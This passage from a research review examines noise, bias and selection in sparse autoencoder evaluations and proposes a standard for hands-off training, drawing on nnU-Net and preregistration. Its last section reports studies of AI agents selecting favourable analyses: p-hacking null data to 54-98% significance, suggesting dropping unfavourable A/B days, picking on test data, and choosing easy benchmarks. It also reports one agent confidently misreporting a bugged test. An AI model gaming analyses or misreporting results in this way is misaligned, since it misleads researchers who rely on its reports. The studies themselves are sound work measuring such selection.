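These thresholds cover only scoring noise, so a difference can exceed them and still come from the training seed. To separate the two, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and scored them repeatedly during training. The versions differed in how many nested group sizes, from one to four, the script drew at random at each step.

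Only seven of 34 metrics distinguished the versions with confidence: four measures of reconstruction, two settings of sae-probes, and RAVEL disentangle. On nine others, including one-latent sparse probing, a different version scored best with each of the three seeds. If each version had been trained only once, the choice of the best one would have depended mostly on the seed.

If the versions were equally good, we would expect different seeds to often have different winners. With four versions and a random winner for each seed, the chance of three different winners is 3/8, or about 13 cases in 34 metrics. The versions may be almost equal, because drawing more group sizes mainly makes training less noisy. In that case, showing no difference isn't a flaw in the metric. But researchers often want to compare small changes like this, and most of these metrics can't do that with one run per version.

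The metrics also ranked the four versions differently, with an average correlation of 0.08 between their rankings. The average was 0.44 for a second set of SAEs that Chanin had deliberately made very different.

### Scores for automated explanations

Automated explanation scores depend on more choices than most metrics. One language model reads text that activates a latent and writes an explanation, and another tests how well the explanation predicts activations on new text. Van der Ben and colleagues varied the text corpus, the random sample of examples, the model that writes the explanation and the explanation's wording. They compared the effects of these choices with the effect of the SAE variant on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

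The study used four scores to evaluate explanations of latents. For simulation, a second model uses the explanation to predict the latent's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Detection tests whether the model can identify which passages activate the latent, and fuzzing tests whether it can tell if marked tokens do. Purity measures whether the latent's strongest activations all fit the explanation.

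The four choices together accounted for more variance than the SAE variant for every score on both models. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random sample alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the variant for less than 7%. The variant's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus-8B, where the corpus accounted for 50%. That 11% may not be due to the variant alone, since the Apertus SAEs also had different training recipes.

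These percentages describe the scores of individual latents, but papers usually compare averages over many latents. In units of the total standard deviation, the random sample's 59% share corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.77 (√0.59), and the variant's 7% share to 0.26. If the random sample affects each latent independently, averaging over 250 latents reduces its effect from 0.77 to 0.05, well below the variant's 0.26. Chanin's figures are consistent with this: an average over 1,000 latents moved by about 0.004 between runs.

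Random sampling is therefore mainly a problem for people who select particular latents. For three of the four scores, the ten best latents on one sample overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two random sets of ten would.

The choice of corpus affects averages more. On Pythia-160M, the mean simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending on the corpus, and scoring more latents would not close that gap. Some of the gap may reflect real differences in behaviour, since a latent for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But individual scores were also inconsistent between the Pile and C4, and specialisation is a less convincing explanation there because both are collections of general text.

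The measured difference between SAE variants also depends on the score. Matryoshka and L1 SAEs on Pythia-160M differed by 0.44 standard deviations in simulation but 0.01 in fuzzing. A script can apply the same corpus and score to every SAE, but another script with a different corpus or score might favour a different variant.

### Noise and shared bias

Repeating a run helps with some of these errors and not with others. For S independent runs,

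average result = true value + shared bias + average noise

Averaging S runs reduces the standard deviation of the noise from σ to σ/√S, so nine runs cut it to a third. Averaging does not reduce the bias that all the runs share.

A metric can be very repeatable and still have a large bias. Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder directions among its latents, which ruins its reconstructions. The SAE's sae-probes score, which has almost no noise, stayed at 0.881 because that evaluation uses only the encoder. Its RAVEL disentangle score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. On artificial data from SynthSAEBench, SCR gave a perfect dictionary a lower score than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents removed, SCR and TPP scores also fell as training went on.

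SAEs trained from different seeds can share the same bias. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* reports 200 runs, with 20 random starts in each of ten settings. Reconstruction was nearly perfect in all of them, but together they matched only 215 of a possible 51,200 features. Their latents were also active 10 to 28 times as often as the true features. Another 20 starts would very likely have failed in the same way. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* likewise reports SAEs that explained 71% of the variance in artificial data but recovered 9% of the true features.

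Fixing the random seed can make repeated runs agree more closely while biasing the score. Automated explanation scores normally use a fresh random sample of 1,000 latents. When Chanin used the same 1,000 latents every time, the standard deviation fell from 0.004 to 0.002, but the mean rose from 0.839 to 0.846, probably because the fixed sample contained latents that were slightly easier to explain. This error doesn't cancel when two SAEs are compared, because they have different latents and so different errors.

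Gerasimov and colleagues applied a form of averaging to SAE dictionaries. They pooled the latents from several seeds, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from the latents most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. *Aligned Training* (2026) instead changes how a single SAE trains, and reports better agreement between seeds for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. Neither method would remove a mistake common to every seed, and pooling would favour such a mistake because it reappears.

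### Hand-tuned and hands-off training

None of these studies compared the results of several teams training SAEs or probes by hand with those of hands-off pipelines. They measured the variation that remains when a script fixes everything except the seed. It is still unknown how much variation human tuning adds, and therefore how much a script removes.

Rescoring the same SAE gives partial evidence of how far repeated runs agree. Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, compared new scores for a public SAE with those the benchmark's team had published. Eight of the nine scores differed by at most 0.012, and the ninth, SCR with 500 latents removed, differed by 0.042. All nine differences are compatible with rescoring noise. A shared script can therefore give consistent scores when rerun on the same SAE.

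For training, the closest thing to a comparison between teams is the dispute over L1 and TopK SAEs. Three groups tested how well SAEs of each kind agree across seeds, and one reached the opposite conclusion from the other two. Each group used several runs, so the choice of seed probably doesn't explain the disagreement. More likely causes are differences in the models, dictionary sizes, measures and tuning procedures, which each group chose before training.

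A direct test would give several teams the same activations and computing budget. Some would tune by hand, and the others would each write a script before seeing any results. If the scripted teams all used one script, they would agree by design, apart from differences caused by the random seed. The experiment would therefore also need artificial data with known features to check whether the teams that agreed were right.

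## What a hands-off standard would have to require

A script can make every decision in a training run and still leave its author free to choose which script to publish. A standard for hands-off training would therefore also have to cover what happens before and after the run. Seven requirements would deal with most of the problems found so far in probes, SAEs and AutoML:

| Requirement | Freedom it removes | Freedom it leaves |
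|---|---|---|
| Frozen code, with software versions and all defaults written out | Changing a setting after seeing the result | Writing several scripts and publishing one |
| A declared search space and an equal budget for every method | Tuning the favoured method harder | Choosing a range that suits one method |
| A list of every rule's constants and where someone tuned them | Presenting old tuning as automatic | Using the constants anyway |
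| A log of abandoned runs | Hiding failed attempts | Running things outside the log |
| Several seeds, chosen in advance | Reporting a lucky run | Mistakes that all seeds share |
| Released checkpoints | Keeping an unflattering score from readers | Choosing which tools to train |
| Final tests on models not used to develop the pipeline | Fitting the pipeline to familiar models | Choosing the new models and the metric |

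An equal tuning budget is hard to define. Suppose every SAE variant gets 27 training runs. A search over only the learning rate of a TopK SAE can try 27 values, but a grid search over the learning rate, bandwidth and starting threshold of a JumpReLU SAE can try only three values of each (3 × 3 × 3). Random search helps, because every run tries a new value of every setting, but the standard would still have to specify whether the budget is measured in runs, tokens or processor hours.

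The list of constants should give each value, the models and data used to choose it, and the number of alternatives tried. Some entries would have to be "unknown", but readers would then know to test those constants first.

The log matters because readers can correct for selection only if they know how many pipelines the author tried. Nobody can fully check such a log, though a computing cluster's job records would make it harder to leave runs out.

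Releasing checkpoints takes few resources by comparison. An SAE with 65,536 latents for activations of 4,096 numbers has about 537 million weights, or roughly one gigabyte at 16-bit precision. Once it is released, anyone can rescore it with a metric its author left out.

The last requirement works only once per model. If the author changes the pipeline after seeing the final test, that model has become part of development, and the revised pipeline needs a new model for its final test.

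### How many seeds

The number of seeds should follow from the difference a researcher wants to detect. If single scores have a standard deviation of σ and the difference of interest is d, a normal approximation at the 95% level gives

runs per method ≥ 2 · (1.96 · σ / d)²

Chanin measured a σ of 0.009 for sparse probing with one latent. For a difference of 0.01, the formula gives 6.2, so each method needs seven runs. Chanin's stricter formula gives eight.

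With seven runs per method, the observed difference will pass the threshold only about 55% of the time if the true difference is exactly 0.01. Raising this to 80% takes 13 runs per method.

The calculation also accounts only for scoring noise. If the training seed adds an equal amount of variance, the total doubles and the minimum rises from seven runs to 13. Each run must use a newly trained SAE, because rescoring an old one does not average out training noise.

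A standard can't simply prescribe seven seeds, because the noise depends on the SAE. Chanin repeated the measurement on three others:

| SAE | Noise in one-latent sparse probing | Runs needed to detect 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 latents | 0.009 | 7 |
| GPT-2 small, 32,000 latents | 0.006 | 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 latents | 0.004 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32,000 latents | 0.003 | 1 |

These estimates are rough because, with five scores per SAE, the true noise could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value. For the first SAE, that means between 3 and 53 runs.

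Choosing a steadier metric may help more than adding seeds. Scoring noise on sae-probes was only 0.001, so it would hardly matter there. With a noisier metric, the cost of extra seeds adds up quickly. The blog post *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes* estimates that properly evaluating one change to an SAE's design on language models can easily cost over $1,000 in compute.

### Halving and doubling the constants

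Readers can't tell from a list of constants which ones matter. A simple sensitivity test is to halve and double each constant in turn, rerun the comparison, and report whether the ranking of methods changes. If JumpReLU beats BatchTopK at the default bandwidth but loses at half of it, the results support only the conclusion that JumpReLU is better near the default.

The SynthSAEBench controller has seven constants, so the test adds 14 settings to the default. With seven seeds per setting, one SAE variant needs 105 training runs. Each run takes about 20 minutes on one GPU, so the whole test would take about 35 hours. On a large language model, the test could take more compute than the original study, and a group might have to test only the constants it trusts least.

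Halving and doubling does not suit every constant. A script cannot double an averaging weight of 0.99, which must stay below 1, but it can halve or double the remaining 0.01, which changes how much the average reflects older values. A factor of two is also too small where published values vary widely. JumpReLU bandwidths range from 0.001 to 2.0, or about 11 doublings, partly because the activations have different scales.

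Rankings can also change by chance. If two methods are equally good, their order will flip about half the time regardless of the constants. With 14 altered settings, separate tests at the 5% level would be likely to produce at least one false positive. The report should therefore give the size of each difference and its uncertainty, and correct for the number of settings.

Tajfar and Tajfar give an example of what such a test can reveal. They checked a known regularity in 12 small trained networks with two versions of the same measure. A smoothed version gave the same result at all 21 values they tested for its smoothing constant, in a range they had fixed in advance. A version that ignored feature vectors below a cut-off length gave the opposite result for two of the networks. A pipeline built on the second version would have reproduced that opposite result exactly.

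### Reporting automated explanations

Scores for automated explanations need extra rules because they depend on another language model. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a checklist with five fields:

- the text corpus, with its size and domain
- the number of activating examples and how the script selects them
- the number of independent random draws
- the name and version of the model that writes the explanations
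- at least one measure of stability

For the last field, they suggest repeating the evaluation with new random draws and computing

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent)

If the variance between latents is 0.01 and the variance between repeated scores of the same latent is 0.03, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.25. Van der Ben and colleagues ask for an ICC of at least 0.5 and for the top latents from different draws to overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance.

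None of the four scores reached an ICC of 0.5 across random draws on either model. The highest was 0.35, for fuzzing on Pythia-160M. The low values matter mainly to people who pick out individual latents.

The checklist omits the wording of the prompts and the model that scores the explanations, which van der Ben and colleagues kept fixed. A researcher could fill in all five fields and still try several scoring models. A hands-off standard would have to add both missing items, along with everything about how the SAE was trained.

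### nnU-Net

Medical imaging researchers have widely used a hands-off pipeline for years. It performs segmentation, which means marking the parts of a scan that belong to an organ or a tumour. The usual tool for this is the U-Net, a convolutional network from 2015 that researchers used to reconfigure by hand for each new kind of scan. Isensee, Jaeger and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, replaced this manual work with nnU-Net ("no new net"), which configures itself from the training data.

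nnU-Net divides settings into three groups, which the 2019 paper calls blueprint, inferred and empirical. *How good nnU-Net for Segmenting Cardiac MRI* (2024) calls them fixed, rule-based and empirical.

| Group | Examples | How nnU-Net sets them |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Loss function, training schedule, data augmentation | Same values for every dataset |
| Rule-based | Network layout, patch size, batch size, preprocessing | Formulas applied to a "fingerprint" of the data, such as image size and voxel spacing |
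| Empirical | 2D network, 3D network, two-stage 3D network or a combination | Best score in five-fold cross-validation |

The rules matter because the settings depend on one another. A finer image resolution makes the images larger, which calls for larger patches and a different network layout. Larger patches use more memory, so the batch has to be smaller. The rules adjust these settings together, so a person who changes one doesn't have to remember to change the others.

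Isensee and colleagues built nnU-Net on ten datasets, then applied it unchanged to others. It set a new best result for 29 of the 49 structures to segment across 19 datasets. That total includes the competition whose training data they had used for development, so only the remaining datasets were a pure test on new data.

Of the nine variations of the recipe compared on the ten development datasets, five came first on at least one dataset. A group that tested on a single dataset could have found support for any of the five. This is a strong argument for testing SAE recipes on several models.

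### What became of the newer designs

After nnU-Net, many groups published segmentation networks and reported better results. *nnU-Net Revisited* (Isensee, Wald and colleagues, 2024) retested some of them on six datasets, using five-fold cross-validation and the same type of GPU throughout. Most failed to beat the original nnU-Net. The table shows part of the results for KiTS, a dataset of kidney tumour scans. The Dice score measures overlap with the correct region, with 100% being a perfect match.

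| Method | Dice score | Training hours |
|---|---|---|
| Original nnU-Net | 86.0% | 9 |
| nnU-Net, largest new version | 88.7% | 66 |
| MedNeXt, a newer convolutional network | 88.3% | 68 |
| U-Mamba | 86.2% | 24 |
| U-Mamba without its Mamba layers | 86.0% | 24 |
| SwinUNETR, a Transformer design, in nnU-Net | 81.3% | 15 |
| SwinUNETR in Auto3DSeg, a rival framework | 52.8% | 9 |

The U-Mamba paper credited the model's gains to its Mamba layers, a recent alternative to Transformers, but compared the model with a plainer network. When Isensee and colleagues removed those layers and kept everything else, the scores hardly changed, because the improvement came from a different kind of U-Net underneath.

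MedNeXt did better than the original nnU-Net on all six datasets, so not every new design failed the benchmark. But MedNeXt took far longer to train, and a larger nnU-Net closed the gap on KiTS.

Isensee and colleagues also checked whether the datasets could be used to distinguish between methods. For each dataset, they divided the variation between methods by one method's variation across the five folds. On BTCV, a popular set of only 30 scans, the ratio was below one, so noise may exceed the differences researchers want to measure. SAE researchers could compute the same ratio for each benchmark score before relying on it.

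nnU-Net's own developers ran these tests of its rivals, which left them open to a charge of bias. Their results from Auto3DSeg partly answer that charge, because a convolutional network also did best among the three methods they tested there. *Benchmarking CNN-based Models against Transformer-based Models for Abdominal Multi-Organ Segmentation* (2026) later added independent support. In that study, a convolutional network beat three Transformer designs under identical conditions, though on one dataset.

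In *Primus*, Wald, Roy and colleagues (2025), a largely overlapping group, then trained nine influential Transformer designs and an nnU-Net on two datasets. The nnU-Net beat all nine on one dataset and eight on the other. For six of the nine, removing the Transformer blocks reduced performance by less than 3%. The group used this diagnosis to build a better Transformer, PrimusV2, which beat the default nnU-Net and matched the best convolutional networks across nine datasets.

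Some papers still make weak comparisons despite having a shared baseline. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) estimates that 53% of segmentation papers have more than a 5% chance of wrongly claiming to beat the previous best. *MedDINOv3* (2025) reports beating nnU-Net by 5.5 points on BTCV, but the result comes from a single cross-validation fold, and Isensee and colleagues had found that dataset too noisy. A standard makes weak comparisons easier to spot, but authors and reviewers still have to apply it.

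### One recipe for every method

The main objection to a shared recipe is that it favours the methods it was tuned on. The effect can be large. SwinUNETR scored 28 points higher on KiTS in one framework than in the other, while only five points separated it from the original nnU-Net. Pretraining also differed between the frameworks, so the recipe may not explain the whole 28-point difference.

Some Transformer runs were unstable during the development of *Primus*, so Wald and colleagues repeated them with a lower learning rate. A strict rule of identical settings would have failed those designs for a reason unrelated to their potential. Wald and colleagues also acknowledge that poorly optimised training may explain part of the earlier Transformers' weakness. The benchmark fairly tested each design as trained, but could not show how good a design might become.

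For SAEs, a fairer standard would let each method use its own rules and constants, under the same budget and disclosure requirements. Isensee and colleagues similarly recommend that authors publish instructions for adapting a new method to other data, or build it into a self-configuring framework. This would make more work for inventors, but everyone else would no longer have to guess how to tune each new method.

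The risk of entrenching a mistake is worse for SAEs than for segmentation. If nnU-Net's rules are wrong for some scans, the Dice score falls, because it compares the output with the correct regions as marked by doctors. If an SAE recipe sets L0 too low, no comparable score reveals the mistake, and every group that follows the recipe will find the same mixed features. Tests on artificial data with known features could catch some of these mistakes. The recipe should also have version numbers and a review date, so that researchers can replace it without first proving it wrong.

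### Preregistration and multiverse analysis

Preregistration is a less demanding option. Researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before they see the data, so readers can tell planned tests from later ideas. A frozen script is a very exact plan, but it leaves out things that preregistration covers, such as the claim to be tested and the result that would count against it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists further choices to settle in advance, including model versions, prompts, seeds and the rules for excluding runs.

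Preregistration is weaker here because language models and their activations are usually available before anyone registers a plan. A researcher can try ten pipelines in private on Gemma and then preregister the best. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that ordinary preregistration therefore cannot protect analyses that use language models, and proposes registering for a model that does not yet exist. For SAEs, this would make the final test much harder to game, but researchers would have to wait for a release. A plan can also turn out to be flawed. If somebody finds a bug like the one in Bloom's ghost gradients, they should fix it and report the results from both before and after the fix.

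In a multiverse analysis, which Steegen and colleagues proposed in 2016, researchers run every combination of defensible choices, rather than defending one pipeline, and show how the conclusion varies. The number of runs multiplies with each added decision. Five decisions with three options each make 243 pipelines, and running each with seven seeds makes 1,701 runs. At 20 minutes per SAE, that is 567 hours of processor time on artificial data alone.

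For ordinary statistics, AI agents have made this affordable. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had agents analyse whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They kept 4,392 analyses that passed a review by another AI model, at a total cost of about $100. Of these, 71% gave a negative effect and the rest gave a positive or zero one. The range covering 95% of the results was 2.8 times as wide as a typical single analysis's confidence interval, so the choice of analysis added more uncertainty than sampling people did.

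They also define an m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among the alternatives:

m = 2 · (the smaller of the share of analyses at or below the result and the share at or above it)

Suppose 1,000 probe pipelines compare two methods, and only 12 show an advantage at least as large as the published one. The m-value is 0.024, which suggests that the published pipeline was an unusually favourable choice.

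The m-value depends on which pipelines people consider defensible, and a multiverse full of bad pipelines can make a good result look extreme. Multiverse analysis suits probes because fitting them takes little compute. For SAEs, halving and doubling the constants is a small, feasible version of the same analysis.

### Tuning by AI agents

An AI agent can now do the tuning that researchers used to do by hand. Having no human make decisions during the run doesn't necessarily make the result hands-off, because the agent can look at results, change its approach and choose which version to report, just as a person can.

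Whether agents select favourable analyses depends a good deal on the instructions. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A single test chosen in advance would be significant 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of cases and GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, as would be expected from picking the best of about 15 and 41 independent tests, respectively. Across all four agents tested, the rate ranged from 54% to 98%. Some agents corrected their p-values for multiple testing, but this did not solve the problem because they had chosen which tests to count after seeing the data.

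Agents may select for a striking result without being asked to. Miao and colleagues told agents to analyse the immigration data rigorously but gave them opposing beliefs. The two groups produced nearly the same results in the first round of modelling, then diverged over ten rounds, and their choice of a final analysis widened the gap. Panels of human experts reviewed a sample of 40 analyses from all four of the study's topics, and for 31 of them, most of the panel found no major error. The selection was visible in the full log, but reading the final code would not have revealed it.

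*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that an agent used in commercial A/B testing sometimes suggested removing days with unfavourable readings. The team now audits completed sessions for such advice.

Other experiments found less selection. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), telling two agents to choose the result closest to a hypothesis barely changed their estimates, though one changed its verdict. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined the code and model calls behind two AI-written papers and found that the agents had dropped marketable claims in favour of negative results. Two papers are a small sample, but they are closer to SAE research than a search for significant p-values is. Together, the experiments give no single correction that would fit every agent and prompt.

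Gunsilius and colleagues instead measure the selection directly, using the fact that an agent can be run again. They replay it on many subsamples of the data and compute

λ = how often it picks the same analysis when that analysis looks favourable / how often it picks it overall

If the agent picks an analysis on 30% of all subsamples but on 60% of the favourable ones, the ratio λ is 2. By Bayes' rule, the p-value should then double, so 0.03 becomes 0.06. The method assumes that nobody changes the prompt in response to the data. It is practical for probes, but an agent that trains 50 SAEs per session would have to train 1,000 for only 20 replays.

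*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), which tests older AI research systems, uses a less demanding check. The check takes five finished candidates and swaps their test scores so that the candidate with the best validation score has the worst test score. If the system's choice changes, it was selecting on test data. The paper also shows that agents can choose convenient benchmarks. When one system was given the best published score for each dataset, the share of its plans that used the easiest datasets rose from 18% to 47%.

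*letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes* describes how one of SynthSAEBench's developers told Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, to improve SAEs on the benchmark. The F1 score rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and later to 0.97, which matched supervised probes. Claude took one of the main ideas from a 2010 paper that the developer didn't know. In a comment, another researcher reports reaching 0.989 with a different solution.

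The gains had not carried over to language models when the post appeared. One setting of the new encoder seemed to fail there, and with milder settings the developer couldn't distinguish improvement from noise. The developer suspects that Claude partly fitted its design to the one artificial dataset. In one session, a bug kept the code from testing the idea, and Claude confidently concluded that the idea didn't work.

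A standard could treat an agent in two ways, depending on when it works. If the agent designs a recipe that people then freeze, its work is development, and the log of abandoned runs should include every SAE it trained. If the agent tunes each new SAE, it is part of the pipeline. The list of constants should then include its model version, prompt and tools, and every method in the comparison should get the same agent with the same budget. In both cases, the agent must not see the final test data.

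A hands-off standard would also have to log human steering. The developer of the SynthSAEBench experiment edited the list of ideas while Claude was working, and some of the successful changes were already options in the developer's own code. An agent can bring in human tuning this way even if no person changes a hyperparameter. Each edit to the instructions would therefore start a new version of the pipeline, and the log would record what the person had seen before making the edit.
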